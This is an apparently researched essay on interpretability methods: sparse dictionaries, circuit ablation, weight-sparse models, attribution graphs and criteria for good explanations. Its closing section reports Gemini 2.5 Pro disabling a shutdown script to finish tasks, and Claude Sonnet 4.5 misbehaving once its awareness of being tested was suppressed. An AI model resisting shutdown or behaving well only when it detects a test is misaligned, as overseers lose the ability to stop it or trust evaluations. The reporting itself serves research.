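The objective of a standard sparse autoencoder depends on one layer's activations, not on later layers. Suppose three networks have the same hidden units as the small network but different output layers. On the input (1, 4), h1 is 0 and h2 is 3 in all three.

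| Output layer | Output | Output with h2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| y = h1 + h2 | 3 | 0 |
| y = h1 − h2 | −3 | 0 |
| y = h1 | 0 | 0 |

The three networks have identical hidden activations, so the same autoencoder fits them equally well. But h2 raises the first network's output, lowers the second's and has no effect on the third's. We can determine which effect h2 has in a given network only by intervening or by inspecting the later weights.

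Without either, a sparse dictionary is evidence about how activations vary across inputs. If the conditions for uniqueness hold and training succeeds, it identifies directions that tend to be active separately. Joshi and colleagues place it on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, association. It is also some evidence of where to look for causes, since a network with limited room for features is unlikely to keep ones it never uses. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that this works for some well-labelled features. But unused information can remain. In Huang and Chang's vision transformer, the final layers still carried the object count in places where changing it did not affect the answer.

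A variable's absence from a sparse dictionary is even weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it. A network may rely on a quantity that is active on nearly every input, such as a word's position in a text, but the sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder less likely to give that quantity its own dictionary item. In the small network, the sum h1 + h2 is nonzero whenever the two inputs differ. The autoencoder learns h1 and h2 instead because they are sparser, even though the output depends only on their sum.

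## Explaining a network by a sparser circuit or substitute

A sparse dictionary describes which features are active at one layer, but to explain an output, researchers also need to say how those features affect one another. This is complicated in an ordinary network, where almost every part is connected to thousands of others. To simplify it, researchers can either cut a small circuit out of the network and study it alone, or build a substitute that behaves like the network but has fewer connections or active parts. Either way, the system they explain differs from the original network.

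### Cutting out a circuit and scoring it

To test a circuit, a researcher leaves its parts running, fixes all other parts at constant values, and measures how well the result still does the task. The circuit's size is the number of parts or connections it keeps. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use two scores. Let Q be the average task score, meaning the model's score for the right answer minus its score for wrong ones:

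sufficiency = Q(circuit alone) / Q(intact model)
drop = Q(intact model) − Q(model without the circuit)

The first score measures how far the circuit is sufficient for the task, and the second how far it is necessary.

The results depend on the constants at which we fix the removed units. Suppose we keep only h1 in the small network that computes |x1 − x2|, leaving three of its six connections. We can fix h2 at zero or at 0.75, its average over the four inputs used earlier.

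| Input | Intact network | h2 fixed at 0 | h2 fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Exactly right | – | 75% | 0% |
| Mean squared error | – | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| Average output, as a share of the intact network's | – | 67% | 100% |

Zero ablation looks better on the first measure, and mean ablation looks better on the other two. The score in the last row is perfect only because the circuit's errors on different inputs cancel out when averaged.

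The choice of ablation also affects how large a circuit has to be. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) looked for circuits for completing sentences such as "when mia was at the park, she". About 10 nodes were enough with zero ablation, but mean ablation required about 100. A commenter on Drori's post had generally found the opposite in other experiments, so neither ablation always requires the larger circuit. A circuit's size means little unless the researcher reports the ablation used and the score the circuit had to reach.

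### Training with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that they could get much smaller circuits by changing how they trained the model. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

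They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. The search gives every node an on/off switch and uses gradient descent to reduce both the loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off stay at their average value over the training data.

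At any task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. Early in the model, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
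2. When the string has to close, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
3. A positive signal raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative signal raises the score of a single one.

A second circuit, which determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two, provides stronger evidence because it was used to predict a mistake. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. A long list should therefore dilute the signal. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The complete sparse model did fail on long nested lists, as predicted. So did dense models of similar ability,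 though they might fail for a different reason.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but harms performance. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

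They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer, so that a run could start in one and finish in the other. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel to its value for a single mark, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

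These two experiments show that the sparse model can help researchers find directions that control the dense one. The dense model may still follow different steps from the sparse one, since steering can work along directions that don't correspond to any variable the model uses.

### Circuits created by pruning

Drori repeated the main comparison on small language models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, but their advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third. Drori found that the search for a small circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

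One test used a nonsensical task: the correct next word was "when" if the sentence contained a female name and "is" if it contained a male one. For example, the correct word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. This was larger than the 10-node circuit for ordinary pronouns, but still very small.

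Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the intact model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

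Some nodes also changed their function. One responded to male names in the intact model but to female names in the pruned one. An attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly once the other nodes were held fixed.

Pruning can have these effects because choosing which parts to remove is also a way of programming the network. If two parts contribute 3 and −3 to an answer, they cancel, but removing only the second raises the answer by 3. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can find removals that produce almost any behaviour. Another commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to ablate. A circuit that works only with a particular set of removals should fail this test.

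Drori criticizes the pruning method and doesn't claim that sparse training is a mistake. Drori also used zero ablation and two-layer models, so the results may not apply equally to OpenAI's circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge mean ablation is an imperfect test. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good results when they replaced irrelevant nodes with values from other texts. Their successful prediction about long lists is more convincing because they tested it on the complete model.

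### Explaining single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) sets one weight at a time to zero, leaving the rest of the model intact instead of pruning it, and records where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

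To test the rule, they first keep the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.01, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only in the other places gives a loss of 2.09, those places recover 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, which are both 90% here. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

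The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
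| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, but the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a model people can understand.

Part of the gap may exist because individual weights have larger effects in sparse models. Few weights in the dense models affected the loss much, and small effects are hard to measure. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule, perhaps partly because the rules are simple and can refer to nearby words but not to meaning.

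### Factoring a dense model's weights

Yan and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, approximates a weight matrix W from an ordinary trained model as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A, paired with the matching row of B, acts as a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can rank these units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the best ones and fix the others at their averages.

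Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. They compared methods whose replacements predicted text almost equally well. Their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those of rival methods to reach the same sufficiency or drop. This was also true for GPT-2 when they used zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

As a control, they split a GPT-2 matrix into factors that reproduced it exactly but had few or no zeros. The resulting circuits needed more connections than the sparse method's, so factoring alone does not explain the reduction. The sparse method has some built-in advantage, because a unit with mostly zero weights has fewer connections to count, but it did not need enough extra units to cancel that advantage.

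They also replaced all 48 attention and perceptron matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90, but further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text.

Yan and colleagues, however, measure sufficiency against the factored model rather than the original. A sufficiency of 100% would mean that the circuit does the task as well as the factored model. The main evidence that the factored model resembles the original is that it predicts text about as well, but two models can have the same average loss while making different mistakes. The further training could also make the two models differ more, because it rewards good predictions whether or not they match the original's.

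### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to replace a model's computations rather than its weights. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a perceptron's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the original model's perceptrons produces a *replacement model*.

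The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. It chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes easy tokens. They also built replacements for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model.

A substitute that matches the original only half the time can't explain much by itself. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They copy the original's attention patterns and add "error" terms equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. The outputs then match exactly, but only because these terms add the missing amounts, so the match is not evidence that the features are correct.

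An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces its output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow between two nodes is the first node's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second, and a feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the arrows pointing to it. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes and arrows. The table shows the effect of this pruning for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score estimates how much of the influence on important nodes the graph accounts for.

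| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph describes the substitute, so the researchers test its predictions by intervening on the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main routes. One works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and the other estimates the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6" in the original model, the features for the last digit of the sum weakened, those for its size stayed mostly the same, and the model answered 98. The two routes are therefore separate in the original too, at least for this sum. The graph was less useful for predicting which wrong answer the model would give. An answer of 98 fits the model having added 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92,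 because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured more generally how well the substitute matched the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more in later layers.

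Their case studies are less strict than these measurements. They usually changed groups of features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and held attention patterns fixed. This is enough to confirm that a group of features pushes the answer in a certain direction, but not to confirm the much finer detail in the graphs.

Some explanations leave out the main step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model found that word, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

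### From the substitute to the original

A substitute can match the original's activations but misrepresent how they cause one another. For example, the original might compute y = 6x in two steps, with m = 3x and y = 2m, while a cross-layer substitute computes both m and y directly from x. Only setting m would tell the two apart, because this changes y in the original but not in the substitute.

This can happen with real transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step paths. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from their research model. On a prompt about capitals, the graph built with separate transcoders for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers,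 but the cross-layer graph does not. They accept this in exchange for shorter graphs, but if the features do reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

Many scientific explanations rely on simplified substitutes. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period treats the restoring force as proportional to the angle. This overstates the force by about 0.5% at 10 degrees and about 21% at 60 degrees. The formula is false of every real pendulum, but it explains why a small swing takes almost the same time as an even smaller one. Physicists can trust it for this purpose because they can use the exact law to work out how large the error is and which conclusions it affects.

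Ameisen and colleagues similarly compare a local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point. The comparison is reasonable for small changes to one prompt, but no theory predicts how far from that prompt the approximation holds. Researchers therefore have to measure the error, and their measurements cover only the changes they try. Replacing a chain of causes with a shortcut is also different from leaving out small forces. The shortcut may not change the output, but it omits the chain that a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe.

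Causal abstraction provides a suitable standard if we treat the substitute as the simple model and the original network as the detailed one. The researcher has to say which parts of the two correspond, then show that matching interventions have matching effects. The tests should include inputs and interventions that were not used to fit the substitute, because training can otherwise produce the agreement. They should also cover the intermediate steps, to detect whether the substitute reaches the same output by a shortcut. The error terms have to be small in the part of the computation that the explanation describes, though they can be large elsewhere.

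A weight-sparse model trained from scratch supports a different kind of inference, closer to studying mice to learn about human disease. It isn't fitted to a particular dense model, so its parts have no counterparts in one for researchers to intervene on. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share circuit patterns. As evidence, they report that the same tokens tend to be easy or hard to predict for both kinds of model, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts. This suggests the models behave similarly, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a circuit found in the sparse model is a hypothesis that must be tested in the dense one. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

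### Whether sparsity is found or made

Some researchers think sparse methods reveal structure that dense networks already have. On this view, superposition makes a dense network a compressed version of a much larger sparse one, and a good substitute undoes the compression. The opposite view is that the structure comes from the training penalty or from the analyst's search.

The sparsity of a weight-sparse model is real even though training creates it, because the missing connections are absent from the model itself. Tests on single weights also show that some of the remaining connections have identifiable roles. In Drori's nonsense task, by contrast, the search produced a circuit for something the model had no reason to do. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes guaranteed sparse interactions as the method's main advantage, and the need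 to train a new model as a drawback that researchers accept in return for clean circuits.

The evidence on whether dense models already contain sparse structure is mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the perceptrons' neurons, which require no fitted dictionary, describe a model about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits using those neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did considerably better than neurons on their measures of sparsity and interpretability. This could mean that transcoders uncover structure that single neurons hide, or that training a dictionary to be sparse makes it look tidier than the model is.

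Researchers can distinguish these possibilities one claim at a time by intervening on the original network. The two routes in the addition example passed such a test, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of the transcoder. Yan and colleagues' factors need a further control, because sparse factors can approximate any matrix if enough error is allowed. Applying the method to networks with random weights would show how much of the saving in connections depends on what the model has learned. Some abilities of large models may also have no sparse description at all, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers using a method that always returns a small circuit could detect this only by also measuring what the circuit leaves out.

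## What makes one explanation better than another

Two explanations can pass the same tests on the original network without being equally good. One may hold only for the prompts that researchers tried, or include so much detail that the important part is hard to find. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several standards for comparing causally accurate explanations. Which standards matter most depends partly on the field's goals, which researchers disagree about.

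### Stability, proportionality and specificity

Woodward argued in a 2010 paper on causation in biology that true causal claims can differ in three ways that affect how much they explain.

A causal relation is *stable* if it continues to hold when background conditions change. In the small network that computes |x1 − x2|, raising h1 by 1 raises the output by 1 whatever the inputs. The input x1 also affects the output, but less stably, since raising it by 1 changes the output from 2 to 3 on (3, 1) and from 3 to 2 on (1, 4). An explanation in terms of h1 therefore lets us predict more about runs we haven't examined. The effect of the heads outside GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit is extremely unstable, because removing them lowers the score when the circuit is intact and raises it when the circuit has been removed.

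A cause is *proportional* to its effect if it includes the detail that makes a difference and leaves out the rest. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet triangle, "because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since crimson would have worked too. In the equality network, "h1 was 1 and h2 was 0" is also too narrow. If the items in the second pair match, the answer depends only on whether those in the first pair differ, and swapping the values of h1 and h2 doesn't change the answer. The "switch" account of the network that outputs the larger of two numbers is instead too coarse, because it includes the direction of the difference but leaves out its size, which the output depends on.

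Proportionality is always relative to a chosen effect. When Llama answers "February", the answer depends only on the sum leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 12, so 2, 14 and 26 are equivalent. But Feucht and colleagues also patched the model's intermediate sum into addition prompts, and explaining those results requires knowing that the sum was 14.

*Specificity* is how finely a cause controls its effect. Both the power switch and the tuning dial of a radio affect what we hear, but only the dial selects the station. In OpenAI's sparse circuit for closing strings, the neuron that marks the opening quotation mark is like the switch, and the one that records its type is like the dial.

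Woodward also calls a cause specific if it has few other effects. A steering vector that makes a model refuse more often but garbles its grammar is not specific in this sense. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which features interfered with each other less during interventions when a training penalty pushed them towards right angles.

### Explanatory virtues

Woodward's criteria rank claims that are already true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) instead look for "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of their motivating cases is a pair of earlier studies that proposed incompatible mechanisms for networks trained on the same algebraic task. Both explanations seemed valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

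Their framework combines four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science:

- **Bayesian.** A good explanation makes the observed data probable (*accuracy*), makes narrow predictions (*precision*) and is plausible given what we already know (its *prior*).
- **Kuhnian.** Thomas Kuhn's criteria were accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, meaning success with data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
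- **Deutschian.** Explanations should be falsifiable, as Karl Popper required. David Deutsch added that they should be *hard to vary*, so that nobody can easily adjust them to fit awkward results.
- **Nomological.** Explanations should appeal to general laws, following Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim.

The framework gives formulas for most of these virtues. For example, it divides the logarithm of accuracy into two parts. *Descriptiveness* measures how well an explanation accounts for each observation separately, and *co-explanation* measures how much better it accounts for them together:

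co-explanation = log [P(all observations) / product of P(each observation)]

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly. One explanation treats the answers as unrelated, each with a 50% chance of being right. Another attributes both to a single attention head that works half the time. Both explanations give each correct answer a probability of 50%, but the first gives the pair a probability of 25% and the second gives it 50%. In base-2 logarithms, the first explanation has a co-explanation of 0 and the second has 1. Precision can be divided in the same way, into *power* for single observations and *unification* for several.

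An explanation counts as hard to vary if small edits can't increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. For instance, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data about a million times more probable. This is a sensible test for ad hoc repairs, but an explanation can pass it even if many small edits would leave it almost as good, so the name "hard to vary" doesn't quite fit.

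Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They use a rubric to assess several methods, and the main results are below.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Falsifiable, and fewer groups make it simpler | Not causal, and often inaccurate |
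| Sparse autoencoders | One dictionary explains many activations | Features with little effect on the output are free parameters |
| Circuits | Causal, and tested by intervention | Usually studied one at a time, with few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity together | Not yet workable for much larger models |
| Full trace of the network's computation | Exact and causal | Not simple, and predicts nothing new |

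Accuracy isn't enough to make an explanation good. The full trace in the last row is a valid mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but readers learn little from it.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to measure explanations. Its formulas require an explanation to assign probabilities to data, which a label such as "curve detector" doesn't do. The scores are therefore judged rather than calculated, based on how well each method takes account of a virtue. Adding them up would count descriptiveness and co-explanation twice, because together they make up accuracy.

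The checklist identifies a real gap, since most circuit studies explain only one behaviour, even though components such as induction heads contribute to many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Simplicity is hard to define, and different measures of it can rank the same explanations in different orders. One can count the entities in an explanation (parsimony), count the bits needed to write it down (conciseness), or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it (Kolmogorov complexity).

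Sparse autoencoders illustrate the difference. Suppose we describe a set of activations by naming each active dictionary item and giving its strength in 8 bits. Naming one of 4,096 items takes 12 bits, and naming one of 65,536 takes 16.

| Dictionary size | Active items | Bits per active item | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| 65,536 | 36 | 24 | 864 |

The larger dictionary gives a sparser but longer description. Larger dictionaries also encourage feature splitting, which a researcher who looks only at sparsity may mistake for progress. Ayonrinde and others therefore proposed in 2024 that researchers choose autoencoders by description length. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this criterion discourages unwanted splitting, provides a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and makes the explanation unique.

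The first two benefits are plausible because each item takes longer to name as the dictionary grows. Uniqueness is more doubtful, since two descriptions can have the same length, as "A alone" and "B alone" do for a network with two copying units. Like sparsity, description length does not depend on what later layers do with the activations.

### Compact proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test, turning an explanation into a mathematical proof about the network's performance. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The explanation is better if this minimum is higher and the computer needs fewer steps to check it. If the explanation is mistaken, the guarantee still holds, but the minimum may be low.

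The small network shows how this works. Suppose each input is a whole number from 0 to 99, so there are 10,000 possible pairs.

| Proof | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every pair | 10,000 | 100% |
| Treat x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 separately | 2 | 100% |
| Treat only x1 ≥ x2 | 1 | 50.5% |

The second proof relies on knowing how the two units divide the work. The third is shorter but covers only 5,050 of the pairs. Like the full trace, running every input is exact but requires no insight.

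Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Wilson Wu and colleagues then applied the method to the algebraic task with the two incompatible explanations. Neither earlier explanation gave them a useful guarantee. With their own explanation, which combined elements of both, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Testing the explanations for both simplicity and accuracy settled a dispute that could not be settled from outputs alone.

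The method becomes much harder to use as networks grow, because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small connections that each move a score up or down by 0.01. If their signs are random, their combined effect is usually about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 10. In a large model, such allowances can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling the method as an open problem.

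### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A less demanding test is whether an explanation predicts something that nobody used to construct it. The network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers has a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and halves the sum of its three units. Someone who knows only that it "outputs the larger number" would expect −1 on the input (−1, −3), but the mechanism gives unit values of 2, 0 and 0, and so correctly predicts an output of 1. Examples with positive numbers would not reveal this mistake.

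*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by trying to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer questions correctly. It used five tasks: identifying indirect objects, judging whether a price lies in a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to withhold facts about Harry Potter. Each task also had two altered versions on which the model did worse.

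Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Using ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, locate a variable from a known algorithm with distributed alignment search.
2. Run the model on a new question, then patch the variable's activation into runs on several of the ordinary questions.
3. Check how often the patched runs give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

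In the indirect-object task, the variable records whether the right name came first or second. If it came first in the new sentence, patching the variable from that sentence into an ordinary one should make the model choose the first name there. If this usually happens, the researchers predict that the model also chose the right name in the new sentence.

They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best version of each method.

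| Altered task | Model's accuracy, before and after (%) | Confidence | Probe on last word of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 96, 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, different language | 98, 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 65, 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased instruction | 97, 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

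Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered tasks, but its advantage was not obvious on the ordinary ones. On the price task, before the currency changed, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. Someone choosing between them from ordinary data alone would have picked the probe, which fell to 0.627 after the change.

Counterfactual simulation also differs from a probe in that it averages over many runs, so these scores don't show how much the causal variables contribute. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on the causal variables and on the remaining activations. Averaged over the ten altered tasks, probes on the causal variables scored 0.78 and probes on the remaining activations scored 0.68. The causal variables did better on 7 of the 10 tasks. This supports the claim that features a model uses predict its behaviour more reliably than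 features that merely accompany success, though the difference is smaller than in the table.

When explanations do equally well under patching, Huang and colleagues also suggest preferring the one whose location better predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Locations with higher interchange-intervention accuracy were generally better predictors, but this stopped being true as that accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but little predictive value, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

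The method requires an algorithm to start from, and it works less well when researchers know little about the mechanism. For exam questions, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format, and on ordinary questions the model's own confidence better predicted whether its answers were right (0.810 against 0.785). The method also predicts only whether an answer will be wrong, not what the wrong answer will be.

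### The case against seeking complete explanations

All these standards assume that large models have mechanisms simple enough to describe. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts connected by many weak, nonlinear links. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from large-scale patterns.

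Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind probably can't capture an advanced model's behaviour. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, a billion times less. If the explanation could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, we could probably have built a much smaller model. Much of a model's size goes to handling unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A compressed explanation tends to leave out these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

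This argument is strong against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. "The model looks up the country's capital" can accurately describe a procedure even if the table of capitals is enormous. Mechanistic accounts can also predict unusual cases. OpenAI used its circuit for closing brackets to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and Huang and colleagues could often predict which altered questions Llama would get wrong. But these successes cover narrow tasks, and neither shows that researchers could anticipate the rare failures of a leading model.

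Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". In one study they cite, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involved in one task, but those parts did less well when the format changed slightly. They also note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Some of their other examples are less relevant, such as saliency maps, which are the kind of method that Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" to exclude.

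Their alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They argue that individual components can't be very informative, because models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. But self-repair and redundancy can also produce this result, and researchers learned about both by studying individual components. Representation engineering also overlaps with current mechanistic work, since both study directions in activation space. They differ mainly in whether researchers also ask how a model computes those patterns and what later layers do with them.

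### Judging work by what it achieves

The interpretability researchers Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a partly similar conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They described how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They recommend judging research by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks chosen to show progress towards a more distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models.

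Their own work on sparse autoencoders persuaded them. For much of 2024, the team tried to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but found it hard to say what a somewhat lower error meant. They learned more by testing predictions. They had expected classifiers built from a few sparse features to work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. However, the autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

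One of their examples of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test to find this.

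Another example required no internal evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Changing the prompt is an intervention on the input, so this is causal evidence, but it doesn't show how the model weighed the two instructions.

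Nanda and colleagues don't oppose understanding as a goal. A proxy task can test understanding, as in one study where researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to discover it. Nanda and colleagues also accept that undirected basic science sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs, and think some of the field should pursue it. They are right that a measure such as reconstruction error can improve for months without anyone learning whether a method is useful.

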